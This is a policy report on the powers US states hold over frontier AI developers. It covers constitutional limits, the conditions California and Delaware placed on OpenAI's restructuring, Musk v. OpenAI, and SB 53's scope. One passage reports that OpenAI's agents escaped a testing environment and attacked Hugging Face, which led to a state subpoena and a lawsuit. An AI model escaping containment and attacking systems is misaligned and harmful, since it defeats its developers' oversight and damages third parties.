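# Which powers states and provinces hold over frontier AI developers

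## What a state can do to an AI company, and what limits it

In the United States, companies must obey both federal and state law. Congress may act only on subjects that the Constitution assigns to it, such as trade between the states. A state can regulate almost anything that touches its residents unless the Constitution or a federal statute forbids it, which is why states license doctors, supervise insurers and decide when an injured person can sue. Provinces in Canada and China and *Länder* in Germany also have their own powers, on very different terms. All of these are called subnational governments. In this report, a "lever" is any legal power that one of them can use to make a company act, stop, disclose or pay.

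Frontier developers are the companies that train the most capable general AI models. Several laws set the threshold at 10^26 computing operations in training. Congress had passed no comprehensive AI law by April 2026, according to *Navigating a National Patchwork* (2026), a briefing from the centrist policy group Center Forward. State legislators proposed more than 1,200 AI laws in 2025 and passed over 180, according to R Street Institute's *Congress Should Lead on AI Policy, Not the States*. Very few concern frontier models. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the think tank CSIS, compares frontier bills through June 2026. Of those, the bills in California, New York and Illinois had won approval.

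### Where the companies are

The five American developers that matter most for state law are OpenAI (maker of ChatGPT), Anthropic (maker of Claude), Google, Meta (owner of Facebook and Instagram), and Elon Musk's xAI (maker of the chatbot Grok). Two states matter for each company: the one that issued its charter, the document that legally creates a corporation, and the one where its managers work. These can differ, because a company may get its charter from a state where it employs nobody.

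| Developer | State of charter | Head office |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Delaware | San Francisco, California |
| Anthropic | Delaware | San Francisco, California |
| Google (parent company Alphabet) | Delaware | Mountain View, California |
| Meta | Delaware | Menlo Park, California |
| xAI (parent company SpaceX) | Texas | Starbase, Texas |

Anthropic's two addresses are on the cover of its *Form S-1* (2026), the document it filed before selling shares to the public, and Meta's are on its *Form 10-Q* (2026), a quarterly report. The last row gives the addresses of xAI's parent, SpaceX, not of xAI itself. xAI merged with X, formerly Twitter, and then SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket company, acquired the combined company, according to Axios' *Elon Musk's SpaceX IPO filing is out* (2026). SpaceX's *Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1* (2026) lists Texas for both addresses. But xAI began as a Nevada company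 with offices in the San Francisco Bay Area, so it also has a history in California.

Delaware and California are in an unusual position because four of the five companies in the table are incorporated in Delaware and have their offices and much of their staff in California. Other states' power over these companies rests mostly on their residents' use of the products.

### Lawmaker, enforcer, chartering authority, buyer or host

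A state can deal with a company in four capacities. As a lawmaker, it passes statutes that bind everyone who does business there. California's SB 53 requires frontier developers to publish their safety practices. Legislators have also considered much stronger measures. An earlier California bill, SB 1047, would have required developers to be able to shut a model down completely, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in 2024. CSIS found no such "kill switch" in the newer bills in California, New York, Illinois or Michigan, and took this as a sign that the idea had lost support. Similar ideas have since returned in two proposals, neither of which is law yet. On 18 November 2026, Newsom proposed emergency shutdown authority for the state, along with baseline safety standards, mandatory outside oversight and a cap on recursive self-improvement, meaning AI systems building better AI systems (Rubio-Licht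 2026, *Newsom pitches California AI rules as US template*). A few weeks earlier, Anthropic had told him that California should be able to ask a court to block models that pose a serious risk (Stanciuc 2026, *Anthropic tells Governor Gavin Newsom courts should be able to block risky*).

Enforcement belongs mainly to the attorney general, the state's chief legal officer, whom voters elect in most states. An attorney general often needs no AI statute, because every state has a consumer-protection statute against unfair or deceptive business practices, and it applies to chatbot companies as it does to other businesses. The attorney general can also sue over a public nuisance, meaning an unreasonable interference with a right that the public shares, and can send an investigative subpoena, a demand for documents or answers, before suing anyone. Fines are often a weaker remedy than an injunction,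 a court order to do something or stop doing it. Texas's 2025 AI law, HB 149, sets penalties of $80,000 to $200,000 for a violation that the company cannot cure, plus daily fines if it continues, but these are small sums for Google unless the violations accumulate. State courts also hear suits by injured people, under liability rules that are largely the state's own.

The law of the state that charters a company governs what its directors owe to shareholders and what purposes they must serve, wherever the company has its offices. Anthropic and OpenAI's operating company are both public benefit corporations, which are for-profit companies whose charters name a public purpose that directors must weigh alongside profit. State attorneys general also supervise charities, including the non-profit foundation that controls OpenAI. The attorneys general of Delaware and California used that authority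 to attach conditions to OpenAI's restructuring in 2025.

Finally, a state can write terms into its own contracts for AI services, and its agencies have a say over the land, water and electricity that a data centre needs. A company can always decline the contract or build elsewhere, so this power depends on how much the company wants the deal. The state has more legal freedom as a buyer, because courts generally treat it as another customer in the market, exempt from the limits on its regulation of interstate trade. Even when the White House ordered its advisers in December 2025 to draft a law overriding state AI rules, it told them to exempt data-centre infrastructure and state procurement, Center Forward notes.

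### How a state reaches a company somewhere else

California's AB 2013, in force since 1 January 2026, applies to developers of any generative AI system that is "publicly available to Californians for use", wherever they are based. *Trade Secrets 2026* (Nathan, Jameson and Hadzimehmodovic, 2026) quotes that phrase from the court's account of the law. These developers must post a summary of their training data on their own websites. A company in Texas or Toronto is covered if it lets Californians sign up, but not if it turns them away.

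xAI sued California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, in late 2025 to stop enforcement. IAPP's *xAI v. Bonta*, from the privacy professionals' association, lists claims under the First, Fifth and Fourteenth Amendments, which protect speech, property and due process. The list contains no claim that California had overstepped its borders. On 5 March 2026 the federal judge, Jesus Bernal, refused a preliminary injunction, an order that would have held off the law while the case went on. He faulted xAI for relying on "generalizations and hypotheticals" about the industry, as Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law* (2026) reported. Jones Walker's *When Courts Become the Regulator*, a law firm's note, adds a necessary caution: the judge held only that xAI had not met the demanding standard for emergency relief, and did not declare the law constitutional. xAI argued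 its appeal on 18 November, and the appeals court had not ruled ten days later, according to Popular AI's *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (2026).

### Three legal limits

Under preemption, federal law displaces state law. Congress can do this expressly, by writing into a statute that states may not regulate a subject. A court can also find a conflict, for example where a federal law orders a company to keep a test result secret and a state law orders the company to publish it. Either way, preemption must rest on an act of Congress. An essay on the Harvard Law Review blog stresses that state laws do not fall merely because the federal government would prefer another policy. This is a problem for the December 2025 executive order, which directs the Justice Department to sue states over their AI laws. In *Examining the Landscape and Limitations of the Federal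 Push to Override State* (2026), the law firm Ropes & Gray expects the likely legal theories to meet significant obstacles in court. If Congress passed a statute preempting state AI laws, states could do little about it.

Where Congress has not legislated, the dormant Commerce Clause applies. The Constitution gives Congress power over trade among the states, and judges have inferred from this that states may not discriminate against that trade or burden it unduly. For years, companies also argued that a state could not pass a law that in practice controlled business conducted elsewhere. If courts accepted that argument, most state rules on AI training would be invalid, since the training can happen anywhere.

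In *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023), all nine U.S. Supreme Court justices refused to adopt an "almost per se" rule against state laws with effects beyond the state's borders. The case concerned California's Proposition 12, which bans the sale of pork from pigs whose mothers were kept in pens too small to turn around in. California imports almost all its pork, so most of the cost falls on farmers in other states, and they sued. They conceded that the law treated Californian and out-of-state farmers alike, so they could not make the strongest argument under the dormant Commerce Clause, that a law discriminates against out-of-state businesses.

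The farmers also relied on an older case, *Pike v. Bruce Church*, which lets a court strike down even an even-handed law if its burden on interstate trade is "clearly excessive" next to its local benefits. *Supreme Court Narrows Dormant Commerce Clause and Upholds State Animal Welfare Law* (Congressional Research Service, 2023) explains how the justices split. Five thought the farmers had plausibly alleged a substantial burden, and six thought courts were able to weigh burdens against benefits. Only four believed both, one short of a majority, so the law survived. The weighing test still stands, and a challenger with better facts could try it again.

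An AI company may have a stronger case against a state's training rules than pork producers had against California's Proposition 12. Justice Gorsuch, writing for four justices on this point, observed that the producers could change all their farms, run a separate line for California, or leave the Californian market. A chatbot company has the same choices when a state regulates what users see, provided it can tell which state a user is in. *The Relevance of Ross to Geolocation and the Dormant Commerce Clause*, an essay in the *Texas Law Review*'s online edition, argues that the validity of state internet laws should depend partly on that ability. Rules about how to train a model are harder to confine to one state. A developer is unlikely to train a second frontier model for one state, so it must either change the product for everyone or withdraw it there. That looks like a heavier burden than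 the pork producers faced, though Proposition 12 also governed what happened on farms long before the meat reached California. The Congressional Research Service notes that the justices did not settle what happens when two states impose contradictory requirements on the same company.

The First Amendment has recently done more damage to state disclosure laws than any other limit. Courts read it to bar governments from forcing speech as well as restricting it, and this protection covers companies. On 9 November 2026 the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California, ruled on two of the state's climate disclosure laws. Business groups had argued that the laws compelled speech, were preempted by the federal Clean Air Act, and violated the dormant Commerce Clause. The court let California continue to require large companies to report emissions from their own operations and from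 the energy they buy (Morrison Foerster, *Ninth Circuit Leaves Core California Emissions Disclosures in Place*, 2026). It blocked the requirements to report emissions across their supply chains and to publish reports on climate-related financial risk, finding that these probably violate the First Amendment. Stempel (2026), in *Court blocks California from enforcing climate disclosure laws*, called the ruling a partial victory for the business groups.

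The split may mean that a state can more safely require a company to disclose facts about its own conduct than its views about other people's conduct or the future. If so, a requirement to summarise training data is probably safer from challenge than one to forecast catastrophic risk from a new model. This is an inference from a climate case, and xAI's appeal is before the same court. First Amendment claims do not always succeed. Law360's *Google, Meta, Tiktok Still Subject To Calif. Feed Algorithm Law* reports that a California federal judge refused to block limits on personalised social media feeds, finding that the companies had not shown an infringement of their speech rights.

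R Street, which wants Congress to take the lead, predicts that many state AI laws will violate the dormant Commerce Clause or the First Amendment. The First Amendment prediction looks considerably stronger, because after *Ross* the Commerce Clause prediction looks weak for any law that treats local and out-of-state companies alike.

### Staff, expertise and the threat to leave

A state may have the legal power to regulate an AI company but lack the staff to use it. Attorneys general have to divide their lawyers among fraud, pollution, drug pricing and much else, and few of those lawyers can judge whether a company tested a model properly. The federal government has a specialist body, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which CSIS reports has agreements to evaluate models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft, xAI, Anthropic and OpenAI before release. A state that wants an independent evaluation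 has to hire an evaluator or make the company hire one. Illinois's SB 315 requires outside evaluation. California added the same requirement to SB 53 in July 2025 but removed it before passage, so a developer there only has to disclose whether it used an outside evaluator. Companies have influenced such outcomes. CSIS concludes that the heavier frontier bills failed, while modest ones that mirror what the industry already does became law.

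Companies can also threaten to leave a state. Delaware has the most to lose, since over two-thirds of the Fortune 500 are incorporated there, according to *DEXIT*, the law firm Husch Blackwell's account of recent departures, which include Musk's companies. Another law firm, Foley & Lardner, counts about 49 public companies that asked shareholders to approve a move out of Delaware between January 2024 and March 2026. Delaware's share of new stock-market listings was 80 to 93 percent for most of the past decade but fell to about 62 percent in 2025. That year, the legislature loosened parts of the state's company law, partly to stop companies from leaving.

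A company can move its charter or head office out of a state, or stop serving customers there, and each step frees it from different state powers. According to Reuters' *Meta in talks to reincorporate in Texas or another state, exit Delaware* (2025), Meta discussed moving its charter to Texas but said its head office would stay in Menlo Park. The move would have ended Delaware's authority over Meta's directors and changed nothing for California. A year later, the cover of Meta's filing still listed Delaware. Moving the head office as well would take jobs and tax revenue from California, but the state's consumer law would still apply to every account a Californian opens. To avoid that law, a company would have to give up its customers in the most populous state.

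### Four questions for any lever

Any use of state power against an AI company raises four questions: why the company is within the state's reach, what the state can compel it to do, what the state's power has changed so far, and what could take that power away.

AB 2013 covers xAI because Californians can use Grok, a link that is hard to break, but it requires only a high-level summary of training data on a website. The law has changed little so far. An illustrator who wants to know whether Grok trained on a particular drawing may find a dataset's source and the period of its collection, but the law does not expressly require a searchable list of works, according to Popular AI. If xAI wins its current appeal, California could not enforce the law against it while its lawsuit continues. An act of Congress could end the duty for every developer.

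## OpenAI's restructuring and the conditions set by California and Delaware

OpenAI began in December 2015 as a nonprofit corporation with a Delaware charter. Its mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that is generally smarter than humans, benefits all of humanity. A nonprofit's directors hold its property for its stated purpose. A nonprofit has no owners, so there are no shareholders to sue the directors if they divert that property. State law gives that job to the attorney general. In Delaware, the attorney general represents a nonprofit's beneficiaries, and *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (Delaware Department of Justice, 2025) identifies OpenAI's beneficiaries as "all of humanity".

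California's authority over OpenAI comes instead from its charity-supervision statute, which covers out-of-state nonprofits that do business or hold assets in California, as OpenAI does. Rob Bonta, California's attorney general, would therefore still have a say if the nonprofit gave up its Delaware charter.

### How two attorneys general came to bargain over a company's structure

In 2019 OpenAI moved all its employees and substantially all its intellectual property into a new for-profit subsidiary that capped what investors could earn, according to *Order Denying OpenAI Defendants' Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026), a ruling in Elon Musk's lawsuit against the company. The nonprofit still controlled the subsidiary, but in December 2024 OpenAI proposed to end that control. A new public benefit corporation (PBC) would run the business, and the nonprofit would spend its money on health care,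 education and science. Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025), from a group of critics that includes a former OpenAI employee, notes that the nonprofit would have had no more power than any other minority shareholder.

Kathy Jennings, Delaware's attorney general, had opened a review that October, when the plan had only been reported in the press. Axios' *OpenAI's for-profit plan questioned by Delaware Attorney General* (2024) explained that she could in theory have challenged the plan in court and delayed it, with billions of dollars of investment pending. She hired lawyers from Pillsbury Winthrop Shaw Pittman and financial analysts from Moelis & Company to provide expertise her office lacked, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *How Delaware helped keep OpenAI from turning into a typical for-profit company*. Her spokesman told the newspaper that the state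 seldom intervenes at this level, and that such cases usually involve a nonprofit hospital.

OpenAI retreated in May 2025 and announced that the nonprofit would keep control of the new PBC, but it did not concede the critics' case. When nonprofits, labour leaders and foundations petitioned Bonta to protect OpenAI's charitable assets, the company replied in its *Response to Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025) that the petition contained "serious misconceptions". It also told Bonta that many potential investors had declined to invest because of nonprofit governance, according to *The End of OpenAI's Nonprofit Era*, an article in Obsolete, a newsletter that covered the dispute for a year.

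The review also let the two officials press OpenAI about its product. In September 2025 they warned the company of "serious concerns" about ChatGPT's safety, especially for children and teenagers, as WHYY's *Attorneys general warn OpenAI and other tech companies to improve chatbot safety* reported. They based the warning on charity law. In a passage that Obsolete quotes, they wrote that safe deployment was "mandated by OpenAI's charitable mission" and that their offices would enforce it. This argument would not apply to Google or Meta, which have no charitable mission.

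### The California memorandum

The California Attorney General's Office's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), dated 27 October, sets out the deal between Bonta's office and OpenAI in 28 clauses. In the central one, clause 22, the attorney general agrees not to object to the restructuring, provided that OpenAI gave him complete information and nothing material changed before the deal closed.

The nonprofit controls the PBC through a special class of shares called Class N. As long as it keeps them, it alone appoints the PBC's directors, and it can also remove them (clause 2). Class N is separate from the nonprofit's financial stake, so selling ordinary shares to the public would not in itself weaken the power to appoint. Under clause 7, the PBC needs the nonprofit's written consent to change its public purpose, sell material assets, issue more Class N shares or, with some exceptions, create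 other shares that vote on directors. The nonprofit could still lose this control, because its own board may decide to give up the Class N shares.

The PBC must have the same mission as the nonprofit (clause 3) and must publish the OpenAI Charter, a statement of principles that is separate from the company's legal charter (clause 4). In the Charter, OpenAI promises to stop competing with and start assisting a safety-conscious rival that comes close to building AGI first. Clauses 5 and 6 restate the duty of the nonprofit's directors to the mission and the public.

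Clause 8 departs furthest from ordinary company law. On safety and security issues, the PBC's directors must consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests. OpenAI wrote this rule into the PBC's certificate of incorporation, the charter filed with Delaware. On all other issues, including pricing and lobbying, the directors can weigh profit as usual.

The Safety and Security Committee belongs to the nonprofit's board. It can require safety measures, including halting a release, even where OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow the release (clause 11). A contract between the nonprofit and the PBC must give the committee an effective right of approval over safety actions, and OpenAI must send that contract to the attorney general (clause 9). The committee's chair may not sit on the PBC's board but can attend all its meetings (clause 10). The first chair under the deal was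 Zico Kolter, a professor of machine learning at Carnegie Mellon University.

Clause 12 commits OpenAI to keep reducing risks to teenagers but sets no standard for measuring this. Clause 13 gives the nonprofit free access to the PBC's models, research and staff where it reasonably needs them, and if the two disagree, the nonprofit's board decides. Within a year, one director besides the safety chair must serve only on the nonprofit's board (clause 14). Most of the PBC's directors must be independent, but the PBC's board decides who qualifies (clause 15). Clause 16 calls for conflict-of-interest policies and for audit, pay and nominating committees of independent directors. Directors who sit on both boards must take annual training on their separate duties (clause 21).

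**Supervision.** OpenAI must publish a report on progress towards its mission at least once a year (clause 17). Not For Private Gain points out that Delaware does not require this of other PBCs. Members of a nonprofit board committee must be available to meet the attorney general's office twice a year, and senior PBC executives every quarter (clause 18). The nonprofit must give 21 days' written notice before it consents to a change of control, a change to the PBC's mission, a cut in the rights of the Class N shares, or a move of either headquarters out of California (clause 19). The attorney general can hire experts to review such a change at the nonprofit's expense (clause 20).

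The notice clause gives the attorney general three weeks' warning of a change but no power to veto it. If he objects, he can use that time to negotiate or go to court. Disputes under the memorandum go to the San Francisco Superior Court (clause 24), and the memorandum ends only if both sides agree in writing (clause 27). No clause sets a fine, so a judge who found a breach would have to choose the remedy, most likely an injunction ordering OpenAI to comply.

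Some of the memorandum concerns jobs more than safety. Its preamble praises OpenAI's hiring and tax payments in California, and clause 1 commits the company to keep both headquarters there, subject to the directors' legal duties. Under clause 19, OpenAI would have to give 21 days' notice before leaving. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote publicly that he had told Bonta the company would not threaten to leave. Obsolete contrasts this with a Wall Street Journal report that executives had privately discussed leaving.

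### Delaware's Statement of No Objection

The next day, Jennings's office issued a statement that it would not object, with OpenAI's commitments as conditions. The main conditions match California's: control by the nonprofit, an identical mission, a rule that only the mission counts on safety questions, and a committee with power to halt releases. The commitments her office listed don't mention OpenAI's headquarters, which is a California concern.

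The two documents also describe the required directors differently. Delaware requires at least two nonprofit directors, including the safety chair, who do not serve on the PBC's board. California requires one "current" director in addition to the safety chair. The total is two in both cases, but "current" is ambiguous. It could mean someone who was on the board in October 2025, in which case OpenAI had to take an existing director off the PBC's board, and a newcomer would satisfy Delaware's wording but not California's. It could equally mean anyone serving when the deadline arrived.

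Supervision by two states protects the arrangement if one office changes its mind. Both attorneys general are elected, and a successor to Bonta with no interest in AI could neglect the quarterly meetings without affecting Delaware's conditions. The two are not fully independent, though, because even the California memorandum measures the directors' duties by Delaware law, which a San Francisco judge would have to apply.

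### What the bargain saved and what it gave up

Not For Private Gain compared the final structure with the one before it and with the plan of December 2024. The main differences are these:

| | Before 2025 | December 2024 plan | October 2025 outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mission comes before profit | Yes | No | Only on safety and security |
| Nonprofit's power over the business | Control of management | That of a minority shareholder | Appoints directors; its committee can halt releases |
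| Attorney general's oversight | Through the nonprofit | Almost none | Through the nonprofit and the agreed conditions |
| Nonprofit governs AGI once built | Yes | No | No |
| Nonprofit's financial share | About 2%, plus all profits above the cap | Roughly 9–19% | 26%, plus a right to more shares |

The attorneys general won stronger concessions on safety than on money. The nonprofit's 26 percent stake was worth about $130 billion, and it gets additional shares if the PBC's share value rises at least tenfold within 15 years. In return, it lost its claim to everything above the cap on investors' returns, which would have mattered most if OpenAI became as valuable as its founders hoped. Not For Private Gain adds that the tenfold target rewards the nonprofit for fast growth, which could bias its decisions about whether to halt a release.

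*Senator Coons statement on Delaware agreement with OpenAI* (2025) welcomed a nonprofit that "remains in control of OpenAI" while the company kept the flexibility to compete. Lawrence Cunningham, who runs a corporate governance centre at the University of Delaware, told The Philadelphia Inquirer that he liked this use of the public benefit corporation form. Public Citizen's *Letter to AG Bonta and AG Jennings* had urged both officials to reject the plan, arguing that OpenAI had in practice been operating as a for-profit since at least November 2023.

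### One year on

The overlap between the two boards has barely changed. In October 2025 every PBC director also sat on the nonprofit's board, and Kolter was the only nonprofit director without a PBC seat. Two executives from banking and finance, David Vélez and Robin Vince, joined both boards in July 2026. On 9 September, about six weeks before the deadline, the nonprofit appointed Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, to its board only. Two of the nonprofit's 11 directors now have no seat on the PBC's board.

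*OpenAI Report Card* (2026), which advocacy groups published for the anniversary, judged that OpenAI had met the minimum requirements for nonprofit control "but not the intent". The criticism is fair with regard to the board, because the nonprofit's strongest formal power is to replace the PBC's directors, and nine of the 11 people who hold it would be voting on their own seats or their colleagues'. Page Hedley, a former OpenAI employee who helped organise the Not For Private Gain letters, made the same point to Obsolete on the day of the deal.

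Other complaints in the report card go beyond what OpenAI agreed to. The report card says the memorandum requires the nonprofit to staff and resource the safety committee properly. It does not, although clause 13 lets the nonprofit demand staff and resources from the PBC. The report card also objects that OpenAI dropped the word "safety" from its mission statement. Clause 3 protects the mission as worded in the nonprofit's certificate of incorporation, so a change in how OpenAI describes itself elsewhere would not in itself break the deal. The report card also lists contracts with companies in which OpenAI's leaders hold shares, including a $20 billion deal with the chipmaker Cerebras about two months after the memorandum. Altman, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and the director Adam D'Angelo all had personal stakes in Cerebras. Clause 16 requires a conflict-of-interest policy but does not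 forbid such deals.

The first serious test came in the summer of 2026, when OpenAI's agents escaped a testing environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. A power to halt releases does little about harm a model causes before its release. But the committee's remit also covers how OpenAI develops models, so both attorneys general can legitimately ask about its oversight of testing. *Delaware DOJ launches probe of OpenAI following Hugging Face hack* (Baker, 2026) reported on 2 November that Jennings's department had served an investigative subpoena on the company. About two weeks later, California sued OpenAI over the same incident (Myrow, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over AI agents hacking a software platform*).

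Neither step shows that the 2025 conditions work, since an attorney general can subpoena or sue a company that has signed no agreement. But they show that the deal did not give OpenAI any immunity. Clause 23 preserves both sides' rights in all other litigation, and in clause 28 the attorney general "expressly reserves all rights".

### Whether the conditions bind

The attorneys general of California and Delaware probably keep most of their legal powers over OpenAI after the restructuring. They have no general authority over public benefit corporations, so they can reach the business only through the nonprofit. If the safety committee approved a dangerous model for commercial reasons, an attorney general could sue the nonprofit's directors for breaching their duty to the mission and ask the court to make them use the committee's powers. Todor Markov, a former OpenAI employee, told Obsolete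 that this duty gives the attorneys general a continuing means of enforcement, and that the outcome was better than he had expected. Not For Private Gain thinks oversight may even be closer in practice than before, because officials can now check specific promises on a schedule.

Proving a breach would be hard because courts are slow to second-guess directors who can show that they considered the right question, and because the safety committee's powers partly depend on a September 2024 board resolution that OpenAI has not published. A breach of the independence rule would also be hard to prove, because the memorandum lets the PBC's board decide which directors are independent. Obsolete counted Altman and three directors with business ties to OpenAI among the board's eight members, which would leave four independent directors, one short of a majority. The board had decided otherwise.

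Shareholders can also work against the nonprofit by removing PBC directors with a two-thirds vote, although they can remove no more than a third of the board in any 12 months, according to Not For Private Gain. The nonprofit can appoint replacements. Its 26 percent stake also makes such a vote harder to win, but the stake will offer less protection if OpenAI issues more shares. Fortune (2026) reported that the company filed for a public offering in June 2026.

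Delaware Public Media's *Delaware and California AGs to act as OpenAI's watchdogs as company restructures* (2025) describes Jennings's continuing job as ensuring that OpenAI puts people ahead of profits. How well this oversight works depends heavily on who is attorney general. Obsolete, which argues that the law should have stopped the restructuring, called the decision political because two elected officials could have blocked the restructuring but chose to negotiate. Federal preemption looks like a smaller threat to this oversight than to most state AI rules, because charity supervision is old, general law that has no AI-specific provisions.

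### Musk v. OpenAI and who else can sue

Like Bonta and Jennings, Musk tried to enforce OpenAI's purpose. He had given the nonprofit about $38 million, and he sued in August 2024, claiming that its leaders had broken a charitable trust, a legal duty to use his gifts for their intended purpose. He asked Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers to halt the conversion while the case went on. She refused in March 2025 because it was a "toss-up" whether a trust existed, according to Law360's *Musk Fails To Block OpenAI From Turning Into For-Profit Entity*.

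California allows a private person, called a relator, to sue over a charity in the attorney general's name if the attorney general agrees. Musk and Shivon Zilis, a former OpenAI director who worked for him, also sought this permission, but Bonta's office refused in April 2025, according to OpenAI's *Statement of Recent Decision* (2025). Musk could then continue only if he had his own right to sue.

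In January 2026, Judge Gonzalez Rogers held that Musk had a right to sue. Before 1964, only the attorney general could enforce a charitable trust in California. That year, in *Holt v. College of Osteopathic Physicians and Surgeons*, the state's supreme court let others with a "special interest" in a charity, such as its trustees, sue too, partly because attorneys general cannot pursue every case. Later courts extended this right to donors who attach conditions to a gift, including one who had paid for a professorship in heart and chest surgery at UCLA and sued because the university had not appointed someone qualified. Gonzalez Rogers put Musk in the same category. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI, Microsoft Lose Last Chance to Avoid Trial With Musk* reported that she also rejected OpenAI's argument that he lost his right by giving through intermediaries, because accepting it would leave many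 charitable trusts without enforcement.

Musk lost anyway, because he had sued too late. The time limit was three years, so he had to show that he neither knew nor should have known of the breach before August 2021. According to Daily Journal, OpenAI pointed to its 2019 for-profit subsidiary, which it had announced publicly, and Musk answered that the breach was not complete, or at least not visible to him, until Microsoft's $10 billion investment in 2023. On 18 May 2026, after three weeks of testimony and two hours of deliberation, the jury sided with OpenAI and the judge dismissed the claims as untimely, according to Fortune's report on the verdict (2026). The jury cleared Microsoft on the same ground.

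So nobody decided whether OpenAI had betrayed its purpose. Michigan Public (2026) reported that OpenAI's lawyer had argued Musk gave his money without conditions, so there was no trust for him to enforce. A win could have forced OpenAI and Microsoft to pay up to $150 billion into the nonprofit, and Musk also wanted Altman and Brockman removed and the for-profit dismantled. He promised to appeal to the Ninth Circuit, according to the Washington Examiner's *Musk vows to appeal after losing case against OpenAI*. That court could revisit his right to sue as well as the deadline.

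For now, a donor with a clear condition and a recent grievance has a reasonable chance of being heard in a California court. A member of the public does not, which is why the groups that opposed the restructuring wrote letters to attorneys general. The *Holt* rule also makes the nonprofit's own directors possible plaintiffs. If it applies to a Delaware nonprofit operating in California, Kolter and Christiano might be able to sue over a breach even if neither attorney general acted, though no court has tested this. The ability to sue would give the two nonprofit-only seats more weight than their share of the votes.

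### Developers with no charity to supervise

Without a nonprofit controlling it, a PBC is accountable to very few people. Delaware's statute requires a PBC's directors to balance the shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people the company materially affects, and the public benefit named in its charter, but does not specify how much weight to give each. A director meets this duty by making an informed and disinterested decision that a person of sound judgment could approve. The company must report to its shareholders on the public benefit at least every two years, but need not report to the public.

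Only shareholders can sue to enforce the balancing duty. In a private company, the plaintiffs must together own at least 2 percent of the shares, which would be worth $10 billion at OpenAI's late-2025 value of roughly $500 billion. In a company listed on a national stock exchange, $2 million of shares is enough. Going public therefore lets many more investors sue, although their main interest would be financial, and they might well complain that the company was giving up too much profit.

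Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, can ask the Court of Chancery to revoke a corporation's charter for abuse of its powers, but this is an extreme remedy, poorly suited to a dispute over whether a company released a model too early. She has no general right to examine how a public benefit corporation balances its duties, attend its meetings or receive notice before it changes its purpose. The 2025 conditions gave her some of those rights over OpenAI because she could have challenged the restructuring in court.

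Anthropic, by contrast, started as a for-profit company, so it never had charitable assets that it would need permission to move. It is a Delaware PBC and has sold shares to the public since November 2026. Its main safeguard is the Long-Term Benefit Trust. As Anthropic described the trust in 2023, its trustees have no financial stake in the company and hold a special class of shares, similar to OpenAI's Class N shares, that lets them elect some of the directors, and eventually a majority. However, Anthropic also let a large enough supermajority of shareholders change the trust's powers without the trustees' consent, and it made no agreement with an attorney general that would require notice of such a change. It is unclear whether a state could supervise the trust as it supervises a charity.

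Alphabet (Google's parent), Meta and SpaceX are ordinary business corporations, so even the weak balancing duty does not apply to them. xAI, now part of SpaceX, was a PBC until it dropped that status in 2024. These companies have no charitable mission that Delaware or Texas could use to ask for a safety committee or a warning before they change course, so a state would have to pass a law to get either.

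## California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act

A statute can cover every frontier developer that meets its definitions, including companies with no charitable mission for an attorney general to enforce. California became the first state with a law aimed specifically at frontier AI safety when Governor Newsom signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. New York followed in December with the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act. In their current form, both laws mainly require a company to publish its safety practices and follow them.

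### What drafters learned from SB 1047

SB 1047, which Newsom vetoed in September 2024, would have regulated much more. Besides the shutdown requirement, the bill, written by San Francisco state senator Scott Wiener, would have required developers to hire outside auditors and report incidents within 72 hours. It would also have put duties on the auditors and on companies that rent out large computing clusters. Experts told CSIS that even strong European supporters of AI safety would have found it overbearing at the time. *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) describes how eight of California's members of Congress took the unusual step of intervening. Newsom objected in his veto message that a law aimed only at the largest and most expensive models "could give the public a false sense of security", since smaller models might be just as dangerous.

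Newsom then convened a group of experts, who published *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) that June. They recommended an approach they called "trust but verify", in which companies disclose what they do about risk and others check it. Wiener already had a smaller bill, SB 53, before the legislature. In July he rewrote it around the group's advice, as he announced in *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure*. A California State Assembly analysis called the result "very light-touch".

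The drafters dropped the shutdown requirement and the duties on computing clusters. But SB 53 still covers only the largest models, the problem Newsom had named, and it adds a revenue test that leaves out more companies. One draft would have required the attorney general to report to the legislature if smaller developers became dangerous, but legislators cut that provision. The drafters seem to have responded more to the industry's opposition than to the veto message.

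### Whom SB 53 covers

The full text is in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an entry in a database of AI laws. The law uses the 10^26 threshold and counts any later fine-tuning towards it. A frontier developer is anyone who has trained a model above that threshold or started to. A *large* frontier developer is one that, together with its affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year. Most of the duties apply only to large frontier developers. Smaller frontier developers must still post basic facts about each model, report serious incidents, avoid misleading statements about catastrophic risk and protect whistleblowers.

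CSIS thinks the thresholds cover only xAI and OpenAI in practice, based on work by the research group Epoch AI, which by May 2026 had identified three models above 10^26 operations: Grok 3, Grok 4 and GPT-4.5. That count is probably too low, because developers seldom publish how much computing they used, and outsiders can see even less of the later training that the statute includes. Starting in January 2027, California's Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to change the definitions, aiming for ones that outsiders can verify.

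SB 53 contains no clause limiting it to models sold or built in California. That hardly matters for the four big developers with head offices in the state. A developer based elsewhere could dispute in court whether the law applies to it, though xAI would have a weak case because it offers Grok to Californians.

"Catastrophic risk" has a narrow meaning. It is a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute materially to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve one of these:

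- expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, with no meaningful human oversight
- a model evading the control of its developer or user

A fall in a company's share price does not count as property damage. The definition also excludes harm that a chatbot does to its users one at a time, however many it harms.

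### What a developer must publish and report

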